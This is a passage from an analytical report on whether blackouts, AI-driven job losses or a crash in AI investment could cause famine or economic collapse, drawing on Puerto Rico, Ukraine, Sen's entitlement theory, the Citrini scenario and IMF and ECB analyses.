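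Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, spoke of deaths in the "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" if the power stayed off for over a year. That is easier to believe, because Blouin and colleagues also find a risk of famine after a year, and dirty water and a lack of medicines would kill many people before hunger did. But it is unclear whether any event could leave the whole country without power for that long. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the grid regulator NERC is among those who doubt that a solar storm could.

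Campaigners often support their estimates with evidence from smaller disasters. Secure the Grid's *Life Without Electricity* (2017) extrapolates from blackouts after storms and heatwaves to a national one. But in those blackouts, lorries and repair crews kept arriving from places that still had power.

### Puerto Rico without power

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to all 1.5 million of the island's electricity customers. The state power company was bankrupt and had neglected its lines for years. Reconnecting the last homes took about 11 months. Harvard-led researchers surveyed more than 3,000 households and found that the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 without water by the end of the year.

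The government at first counted 64 deaths. It later accepted George Washington University's estimate of 2,975 more deaths than normal between September 2017 and February 2018. The Harvard team estimated 4,645 by the end of December, but its sample was so small that the true number could have been anywhere from about 800 to 8,500. Relatives attributed around a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Households told the team that they couldn't get medicines, that breathing machines had no power and that clinics had closed.

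Hunger is not prominent in these accounts, even though Puerto Rico imports about 85% of its food and the storm destroyed most of its crops. The extra deaths amounted to about 0.06 per 10,000 people per day, less than a thirtieth of the famine threshold. Federal agencies shipped in tens of millions of meals, and the charity World Central Kitchen cooked more than three million. But help was slow, and in the first weeks around 10,000 containers of goods sat in the port of San Juan because drivers couldn't get fuel or reach the depots.

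The main reason for caution is that Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people had the support of a country with a hundred times as many people. If the power failed across the whole United States, food would have to come from Canada, Mexico and overseas, or from America's own silos.

### Ukraine under bombardment

Russia has been trying to break Ukraine's power system since October 2022. On 23 November that year, a missile attack disconnected every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control, and most of the country lost power. The reactors were supplying electricity again within about two days. In the summer of 2024, many Ukrainians had no power for 12 or more hours a day. In January 2026, an attack cut off heating to about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks in freezing weather, and the mayor advised residents to leave for a while if they could.

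Most Ukrainians still had food, and the country exported about 50 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 2024. Shops ran on generators, the government opened heated shelters where people could charge their phones, and engineers repaired what they could between attacks. European countries sent transformers, thousands of generators, and electricity through a link they had opened weeks after the invasion. The power cuts surely killed people, through cold, fumes and failed medical equipment, but those deaths are hard to separate from the war's other deaths. The UN estimated that about five million Ukrainians were short of food in 2025, most of them near the front, where farmers can't work their fields and shops have closed.

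Lorries could still get through during blackouts in the rest of Ukraine, but Mariupol was cut off. In March 2022, Russian forces surrounded the city after it had lost power, water and gas, and they blocked aid convoys. People melted snow to drink and cooked over fires in courtyards. Human Rights Watch later estimated that at least 8,000 more people than normal died over the following year, but could not say how many died from the bombing and how many from the lack of water, food and medicine.

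### Who can obtain food

Famines often happen while there is food nearby. People get food by growing it, buying it with what they earn or own, or receiving it from the state or their families. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen called everything a person can obtain in these ways their entitlement, and argued that people starve when this entitlement collapses, whatever the size of the harvest.

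Sen's main example was Bengal, where a famine that began in 1943 killed between two and three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Labourers died in the countryside while office and factory workers in Calcutta bought subsidised rice. Some historians think the harvest figures are unreliable and the shortage was much worse than Sen believed. Even if they are right, a bad harvest doesn't explain why the famine killed farm labourers and not office workers.

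A cyberattack on banks could destroy entitlements in a day, because a family with no cash can't buy bread while its bank's computers are down. But unlike the labourers of Bengal, the family hasn't become poor, and a government that wants to feed it can hand out food or guarantee that shopkeepers will be paid. Sen also observed that famines don't occur in working democracies with a free press, because voters would punish a government that let one happen.

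Recent famines fit his argument. In August 2024, the international body that uses the IPC scale confirmed famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region. By the end of the year, it had done so in four other places in Sudan, and in November 2025 it confirmed famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli, which armed forces had besieged for months. In February 2026, its experts warned that child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more parts of North Darfur. Fighters had looted markets, driven farmers off their land and stopped aid convoys.

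In August 2025, the same body confirmed famine in and around Gaza City, with more than half a million people in the highest phase of hunger. Israel disputed the finding. It had let no food in from early March until the second half of May, while loaded lorries waited a few miles away. More food came in after the October ceasefire, and by December no part of Gaza met the definition of famine.

Many more people are hungry without living in a famine. The UN estimates that 673 million people, or 8.2% of the world's population, did not regularly get enough calories in 2024. Acute hunger, which puts lives or livelihoods in immediate danger, affected 295 million people in 53 countries and territories that year, according to a separate count. War was the main cause for about 140 million of them, extreme weather for 96 million and economic shocks for 59 million. The World Food Programme, the UN's food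 aid agency, expected 318 million people to face acute hunger in 2026.

### Hunger without a blackout

For those 59 million people, the problem was prices and incomes. An economic shock can spread from a rich country to a poor one without damaging any power lines. A country that imports its food pays in foreign currency, which it gets from exports, tourists, loans and money sent home by people working abroad. If a crisis elsewhere cuts those off, the country can afford less food, even if the world has plenty.

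This happened in Venezuela after the price of oil, almost its only export, fell in 2014 and oil production then collapsed. *The economic determinants of Venezuela's hunger crisis* (Rodríguez, 2022) traces the hunger to a fall of more than 90% in oil revenues, which forced the country to slash imports of food and farm supplies. Other economists put more of the blame on price controls and seizures of farms and factories. More than seven million people have left the country. Nearly 60% of the population earned less than $100 a month in 2025, and FEWS NET (2026), an American famine-warning service, found that wages were still not keeping up with prices.

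Sri Lanka's crisis came faster. The country ran out of foreign currency in 2022, a year after the fertiliser ban, and food prices roughly doubled within a year. More than a quarter of the population didn't have enough to eat. The economy shrank by 7 or 8%, less than the 10% that counts as economic collapse. There was no famine, largely because India lent Sri Lanka billions of dollars and other donors sent food and fertiliser.

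Rich countries can worsen shortages in poorer ones by protecting themselves. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) describes a model in which India's rice harvest fails and every country responds by importing more, growing more or switching to other foods. Those responses cut the loss of rice by 14.2% in the most developed countries and increased it by 5.8% in the least developed ones.

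Even a moderate economic shock can kill people. In 2009, the World Bank economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the financial crisis that began with American mortgages would cause 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, most of them girls. They based this on how infant mortality had changed with national income in the past. A crash or deep recession caused by AI could reach families there through lower export prices and less money sent home.

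The number of deaths would then depend heavily on aid. In 2022, Somalia had a severe drought while the war in Ukraine was pushing up prices. Russia and Ukraine had supplied nearly all of Somalia's wheat. Donors sent enough aid to prevent a declared famine, but researchers still estimated 43,000 more deaths than normal that year, about half of them among children under five. The World Food Programme's funding fell by around 40% in 2025.

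## Could AI job losses make the economy collapse?

People who lose their income can go hungry even when shops are full of food, and some 2026 forecasts are about that kind of loss. In these forecasts, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. The workers lose their pay and buy less, so other companies sell less and cut costs by replacing more of their own workers. If nothing interrupts the cycle, the economy shrinks even though it could produce more than ever.

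### Citrini's crisis of 2028

The best-known version is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo to investors, dated June 2028, that looks back at how a crisis began. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it alarmed investors enough that share prices fell that week.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
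|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Companies start laying off office workers, and profits and share prices rise |
| October 2026 | Job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year earlier |
| April–June 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| July–September 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, and software companies begin to default on loans |
| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
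| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and workers' share of national income is 46%, down from 56% in 2024 |

When sales fall in a recession, companies usually cut investment, which should slow the spread of AI. Citrini argues that this time they would keep buying AI. It describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The company has quadrupled its AI budget and still saved $15 million, so weak sales give it a reason to buy more AI. Citrini therefore calls the process a loop "with no natural brake".

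The people who lose their jobs are mostly well paid. In one example, a product manager goes from earning $180,000 to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. By Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so a small number of layoffs among them could hurt shops and restaurants badly. But people with high incomes also own most of the shares in the companies that save money on wages, so some of the lost pay would come back to the same group as profit, though often to different people.

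Outside the pandemic, American unemployment last reached 10% in October 2009, after a recession that cut output by about 4%. If Citrini's 10.2% unemployment came with a similar fall in output, it would be a severe recession but well short of economic collapse.

### Two other forecasts

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The upper figure would approach the US rate in 1933, which was about 25%. His deadline doesn't pass until 2030. Amodei knows what his company's unreleased models can do, but his forecast is also advertising for them.

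In the autumn of 2026, the credit rating firm Egan-Jones claimed in a commentary called "It's Over" that the "complete disruption of the economy is all but certain". *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a summary with much milder details. Egan-Jones expects lower profit margins at consultancies and similar firms, lower returns for venture capital and "short-term pressure on home prices". The summary gives no date or unemployment rate. Landymore notes that Egan-Jones is a minor agency whose opinion carries less weight than those of the big three.

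### How an economy can produce more and still slump

Every dollar one person spends is income for someone else. If AI moves a dollar from a worker to a shareholder and the shareholder spends it, total sales stay the same, though different businesses may get the money. But if the shareholder saves it and nobody borrows the savings to build or buy something, the result is a demand shortfall. Companies are left with unsold goods, so they cut production and lay off workers, who then spend less.

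Lower prices should eventually solve the problem, because people with less money could still buy the same amount, but companies can go bankrupt long before prices have fallen far enough. Employers rarely cut wages, which slows the fall in prices, and shoppers who expect lower prices may wait to buy. Debts don't fall with income either, so a family that owes $3,000 a month on its mortgage still owes that much after its income drops.

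The United States had this kind of slump in the 1930s. Its farms and factories could still produce plenty, but many customers couldn't afford to buy it. In 1933, when about a quarter of workers had no job, the government bought and slaughtered roughly six million pigs to raise the price of pork.

When demand falls, food is still on sale, unlike in a long blackout, so a government can help within weeks by giving people money. It might still fail to do so, as the example of the pigs shows.

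### The size of the shortfall

Nobody knows most of the numbers that determine how deep such a slump would be, so the ones below are assumptions. In this example, an economy produces $100 worth of goods and services and pays its workers $56, the share Citrini gives for 2024. AI takes over the work of people who earned a tenth of all wages, or $5.60. Those people replace 30% of their lost wages with new jobs and benefits, which leaves them $3.92 worse off. That $3.92 goes to the owners of their former employers and of the AI companies.

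If workers would have spent 90 cents of each of those dollars and owners spend only 40, spending falls by 50 cents per dollar, or $1.96 in total. The shops and builders who lose those sales then spend less too. The multiplier is the total fall in spending divided by this initial fall. If it is 1.5, output falls by $2.94, or 2.9%.

| Assumption or result | Mild | Middle | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
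| Lost pay that new jobs and benefits replace | 50% | 30% | None |
| Fall in spending per dollar that moves from workers to owners | 30 cents | 50 cents | 70 cents |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fall in output if people who earn 10% of all wages lose their jobs | 0.8% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| Share of all wages that would have to go for output to fall by 10% | Over 100% | 34% | 13% |

In the mild case, the economy would not collapse even if every worker lost their job. In Citrini's scenario, the workers' share of income falls from 56% to 46%, which would move $10 of every $100 of income from workers to owners. That would cut output by 7.5% in the middle case and 14% in the harsh one, so the scenario's income figures imply a deeper slump than its unemployment rate does.

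All of this leaves out anything that would push spending back up, such as investment in AI. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put that investment at $650 billion a year, or 2% of American output. Only an increase in it would make up for new job losses, though, because the $650 billion is already part of total spending. Moody's Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026) estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to growth in 2026, 0.22 points through investment and 0.28 through spending by people whose shares had gained value. That is about a sixth of the fall in the middle case, and it could disappear if share prices dropped.

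The Federal Reserve can also cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow to buy a house or expand a factory. At the start of 2026 it had room to cut by about three and a half percentage points, less than the five points it cut in 2007 and 2008. Government payments and lower prices would help too.

### How fast the jobs would have to go

These offsets take time, so the speed of the job losses matters as much as the total. Suppose that new investment, lower interest rates and extra government spending together restore demand worth 2% of output each year, roughly what the 2009 American stimulus did at its peak. The United States has about 160 million workers. If the displaced workers earn one and a half times the average wage, a 10% fall in output would require job losses on the following scale.

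| Time taken | Jobs lost per year, middle case | Jobs lost per year, harsh case |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 47 million | 19 million |
| Two years | 29 million | 12 million |
| Five years | 18 million | 8 million |

The United States lost 8.7 million jobs in about two years during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long doubted that AI will do much for productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026). That averages 1.6 million jobs a year, a small fraction of the lowest figure in the table.

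Amodei's forecast comes closer. Unemployment of 20% would mean about 27 million more people out of work than in early 2026. Over five years, that would be a little over 5 million a year, too few to cause economic collapse even under the harsh assumptions. If it happened in one year, it would be enough to cause collapse under the harsh assumptions but not under the middle ones.

### The economists' objections

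Most economists who responded to Citrini thought its scenario was wrong. They objected first to "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) points out that such output cannot exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. Citadel Securities adds that if measured output rises, spending by consumers, investors, governments or foreign buyers must rise too.

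They are right about the phrase, but the rule doesn't prevent a recession. Output, income and spending always match, and in a recession they all fall together. In Citrini's scenario, the economy grows in 2026 and shrinks in 2027, which breaks no accounting rule. Citadel Securities accepts that a lasting slump could happen, but only if companies adopted AI much faster, it replaced nearly all labour, computing power had no limits, investors found little to invest in and governments did nothing. Those conditions look too strict. In the harsh case above, it would be enough for people who earn 13% of wages to lose their jobs quickly.

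Economic Forces also says that prices naturally slow the loop. When AI makes legal advice cheap, people buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues similarly that "the new output has to go somewhere". It says a more likely problem is that regions with energy and data centres grow rich and workers elsewhere don't move there quickly enough, as happened when factories closed in the American Rust Belt.

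Another objection relies on comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide care that would take a person one hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person providing the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for people to do the caring, even though AI is better at both. But that work could pay badly, as it does for the product manager who drives for Uber. The argument also works only if AI has to choose between tasks. If companies could cheaply run as many copies as they liked, some copies could code while others cared for patients. Citadel Securities expects computing power to stay scarce, so heavy demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Human wages may therefore depend heavily on how fast companies can build data centres.

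The critics also trust governments and central banks to respond. Smith (2026), an economics writer, thinks a crash is unlikely and that its remedies are well known. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) reports the argument that the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut rates. In a comment reprinted by Very Serious, the economic historian Brad DeLong complains that the memo never explains how large productivity gains could lead to a liquidity trap, in which rates are already near zero and can't fall enough to revive spending.

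Citrini argues that rate cuts can't stop an AI agent from doing a $180,000 job for $200 a month. That is true but mostly irrelevant, because rate cuts only have to raise spending, whatever reduced it. A stronger objection would be that cheap loans might also help companies buy more automation.

### Why companies might not stop

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might lay off workers even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a company saves $70 by replacing a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that laid off the worker bears only $3.50 of that loss, and its rivals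 bear the other $31.50.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that each further task is harder to automate than the last. The formula for how much a company automates is then

automation = (saving per task − the company's share of lost sales) ÷ difficulty

With very many competitors, the company's share of the lost sales is close to zero, so it automates in proportion to $70. If all the companies decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and automate half as much. Foresight doesn't help, because each company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would fail too, since any company could profit by breaking it. In the model, a tax on each automated task changes what companies choose, while a universal basic income supports the workers but leaves those choices the same.

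However, the saving in this example is twice the lost sales, so the industry still gains from some automation. Full automation would leave every company worse off only if AI cost more than $65, because the saving would then be less than the $35 in lost sales. The trap is therefore most dangerous when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people.

The model also can't show how deep a slump would be. In the basic version, companies always produce the same amount, and the price falls until it all sells. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that lower prices let each dollar buy more, and they don't claim that better AI makes society poorer overall. They also treat money that owners spend in other industries as lost to this one, although it would support jobs there. Their result gives good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, but it isn't evidence that output will fall by 10%.

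*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation from October, tests the critics' point about prices more directly. In the simulation, AI systems compete with people for vacancies and always reach them first, because they don't have to search for a job. The number of vacancies depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment if customers buy little more and almost nothing if they buy a lot more, although it does about a third of the work in both cases. So falling prices can limit job losses, but the effect is strong only for things people want more of, unlike annual accounts, which a company won't order more of just because they cost less.

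In the simulation, when AI is much cheaper than people, most of the effect on employment comes from layoffs, and most of the laid-off workers find new jobs. When AI costs almost as much as a person, layoffs stop and the whole effect comes from people not being hired, which would be hard to see in news about redundancies.

### What payments did in 2020

Jobs disappeared faster during the pandemic than in almost any forecast of AI job losses. Between February and April 2020, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, or one in seven. Unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8%, and output fell by about 9% in half a year.

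Congress sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Total wages fell sharply in April 2020, but households' total after-tax income rose by more than 10%. Economists at the University of Chicago calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned at work. By a measure that counts government payments, the US poverty rate fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020.

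The JPMorgan Chase Institute, a research arm of the bank, tracked customers' accounts and found that people who still had jobs cut their spending by about 10% that spring, while those who received unemployment benefits spent about 10% more than before. Some state offices took months to process claims, and people whose benefits arrived late cut their spending by about 20%. So the payments kept people who lost their jobs from spending less, but only if they arrived on time.

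The 2020 downturn is an imperfect comparison for AI because much of the fall in output came from closed restaurants and cancelled flights, which government payments couldn't bring back. Citrini also argues that people accepted huge deficits in 2020 because they expected the emergency to end. Workers replaced by AI might need support for years, and the government would collect less tax from wages. In Citrini's scenario, federal revenue is 12% below the official forecast by 2028.

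Replacing all the pay that workers lose looks manageable, at least at first. In the middle case, it would cost about 4% of output a year, compared with a total federal deficit of about 15% in 2020. It would still strain the government's finances, because the deficit was already around 6% before any AI slump. But the country would still be producing enough to support everyone, and Congress could tax profits or computing power instead of wages. Shortages helped drive inflation to 9% in 2021 and 2022, whereas AI would be making goods and services more plentiful, so the extra money would be less likely to push up prices than it was then.

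### Jobs so far

In early 2026, there was little sign of mass job losses from AI. Citadel Securities noted that unemployment was about 4.3% in February and that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. That month, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, and employers gave AI as a reason for over half of them. By comparison, American employers normally lay off about 1.7 million people a month. Landymore writes that many economists suspect companies of blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

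The clearest warning sign concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed ones, and allowed for changes that affected a whole company. They first found that employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a later figure of 16%. These figures measure how far one group fell behind the other, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall, which would fit companies hiring fewer beginners.

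*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other studies that make it less certain that AI is the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who can link Danish workers to their employers, found a similar fall among young workers, but it was not clearly larger at companies that had adopted AI. A study by Davis found that American employment in industries highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Higher interest rates and a post-pandemic slump in technology hiring began at about the same time as ChatGPT was released, so they could explain part of the pattern.

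Yale's Budget Lab uses the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, and compares that pace with the pace after computers and the internet arrived. It found the mix broadly stable in 2025 and again in April 2026. A problem limited to programmers in their early twenties could easily be too small to show up in such a broad measure, so the Yale and Stanford findings can both be right.

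Companies can't replace many workers with AI that they barely use. Citadel Securities found that the share of working-age adults who used AI for work every day was "unexpectedly stable" in a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. It expects adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. But stable use early in 2026 doesn't rule out a fast rise soon afterwards, and an agent that replaces a whole team might not show up in a survey of the people who remain.

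Productivity figures are another way to check whether companies are replacing workers on a large scale. If companies replaced 5% of their workers in a year without producing less, output per worker would rise by about 5%. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital together, grew by only about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. Several years of mass replacement would show up in that average, though a sudden jump in the last few months would not.

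### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public to predict the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Participants first judged how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, then forecast what would happen in each case. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

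On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. In that case, the median economist expected output to grow by 3.3% a year in the second half of the 2020s and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 59% by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, puts their unemployment forecast for this case at 6%. They expected AI to reduce the labour force by about 10 million people by 2050.

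Participants also gave a low forecast for growth, with a 10% chance that actual growth would be lower. The economists' median low forecast for the rapid case was still 1.2% a year. Those five years could include a recession, but an economy that shrank by 10% would have to recover very quickly to average 1.2% over the whole period.

The survey's results are a rough guide. Only about 3% of the specialists invited finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. The survey also closed before the AI models of mid-2026 appeared. Newer models might not change many minds, though, because the participants disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

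A few months later, some leading economists sounded more worried. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement, "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Newsday quotes its opening: "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The statement says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster.

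It calls for preparation and does not forecast collapse. Korinek told Fortune (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog". Workers suffered at first in the Industrial Revolution but gained in the end. Korinek has argued that truly general AI would not be "another Industrial Revolution", because it could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Citrini makes the same argument. Past experience can't settle it, because no earlier machine could do most of the work that people moved into.

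The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, but economists as a whole are divided. A month before the statement, *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a loss and three a gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

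## Could a crash in AI investment bring the economy down?

AI would have to work very well to cause mass job losses, but the economy could also suffer if AI disappoints. Companies are spending huge sums on data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI services. If too few customers pay, the companies stop building, and their lenders and shareholders lose money.

### What the spending has to earn

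The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. That averages about 3.6% of American output a year, a larger share than went to the railways, the power grid or the internet.

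The spending comes to roughly $1.4 trillion a year. Railway tracks last for decades, but companies may replace AI chips after about five years, so they have to keep spending. If spending levelled off at that rate, customers around the world would have to pay the equivalent of about $170 a year for every person alive to cover it, on top of running costs.

Spending in 2026 was lower, at about $650 billion according to Citadel Securities, but the economy already relies on it for growth. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026. If AI adds half a percentage point, as Moody's Analytics estimated, it accounts for a little over a fifth of that growth, and more than half of AI's contribution depends on high share prices.

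### Companies that finance their own customers

In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, or lends to it, and the customer uses the money to buy the company's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion and its shares rise, although no outside customer has paid anything yet.

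The arrangement works if the laboratory later earns enough from its own customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker's stake becomes worthless and the orders stop. Anyone who lent money to either company because of those orders may not be repaid.

For example, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest buyers of its chips, and to provide another $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*).

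*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors and lenders put in about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. About two-thirds of the money is debt, and the total covers only 68 cents of each dollar promised. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, and the debt still has to be repaid.

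Companies are also borrowing more outside these deals. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, now account for 10% of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% two years ago. Google and Microsoft could repay their bonds from advertising and software income even if AI earned nothing, but a company that only rents out AI computing power has no other income.

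### The falls of autumn 2026

Investors worried about borrowing costs and the profits of AI laboratories in the week of the IMF's annual meeting in October, 凤凰网 reports. Shares in chip companies fell, as did the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public.

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip companies did worse, and the PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187 according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026),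 but was only half a percent lower than a month earlier.

Investors have lost a lot of money, but this is still far from a historic crash. A fall as large as the one after the dotcom boom would take the Nasdaq from its October record of about 27,600 to about 6,000.

### What the IMF wrote

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, included three scenarios for AI. In the best, AI raises productivity quickly and inflation stays low. In another, AI delivers what its makers promise, but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so prices and interest rates rise for a while. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint, investors lose confidence, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices plunge. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower as a result. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most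 likely, according to 凤凰网.

If growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4% that the IMF expects for 2027, the world economy would still grow by about 2% in the worst case. That slowdown would be smaller than the one between 2000 and 2001, when world growth fell from nearly 5% to about 2.5%. In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) cited a milder scenario, in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit would reduce world growth by 0.4%.

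Landymore's headline about taking down "the entire world economy" goes much further than this. In its financial stability report, published the same week, the IMF judged that the risks it listed would not necessarily threaten stability by themselves, but could if weaknesses in the financial system amplified them, according to a Chinese-language summary by 后 (2026), *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*.

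In November, Georgieva told an IMF event that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that if the leg wobbled, it could "lead to financial stability troubles". Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, turned this into an economy "teetering on the brink of disaster". He quotes no other economist, and Georgieva had written a month earlier that AI might add half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. Wilkins also puts the circular financing at over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, which fits the IMF's review of the 14 deals.

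### What the European Central Bank's economists wrote

On 17 August, five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, argued on its blog that share prices were likely to fall. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) think a fall is likely even if investors are pricing AI sensibly and the technology succeeds.

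While a technology is small, investors can spread their money so that its failure would barely hurt them. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't avoid the risk this way, so they want a higher return for taking it. If a share earns $5 a year, investors who want a 4% return will pay $125 for it. If they start to want 5%, they will pay only $100, a fifth less, even though the company earns as much as before. If investors have also been overconfident, prices can fall further.

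The argument is a reason to think a fall is likely at some point, but Andersson and colleagues call its timing "unknowable in advance". They add that prices could first rise so far that even after a correction they would be higher than they are today. The blog carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the bank's.

Much of this was missing from the headlines. Reuters' *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026) at least identified the source as a blog. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) attributed the warning to the bank and made the crash sound close. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) wrote that the fall "could be imminent".

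Andersson and colleagues report that households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds. They do not estimate how much output Europe would lose, but if those shares halved in value and households cut their spending by three cents for each euro lost, spending would fall by about €7 billion, or less than 0.1% of the region's output. This direct effect is small, and Andersson and colleagues are more concerned that frightened savers would withdraw money from funds, forcing the funds to sell other assets and push their prices down too.

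The two institutions seem to disagree about how overpriced shares are. The ECB's economists find American valuations close to their historical peak, while the IMF put the possible overvaluation in January at about half that of the dotcom boom. Part of the difference comes from the ECB economists' measure, which compares prices with average profits over the previous ten years. This makes shares look expensive when profits have risen as fast as they have lately.

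### Why 2008 was worse than 2000

Share prices fell by about half in each of the last two big American financial crashes, but one crash hurt the economy far more than the other.

| | Dotcom crash, 2000–02 | Financial crisis, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 share index | 49% | 57% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq | 78% | 56% |
| Fall in American output | Less than 0.5% | About 4% |
| American jobs lost | 2.7 million (2%) | 8.7 million (6%) |
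| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |

In 2000, most of the losses fell on people who had bought shares with their own money, so few of them owed anyone what they had lost. In 2007, the losses were on mortgages, which banks had financed mostly with borrowed money.

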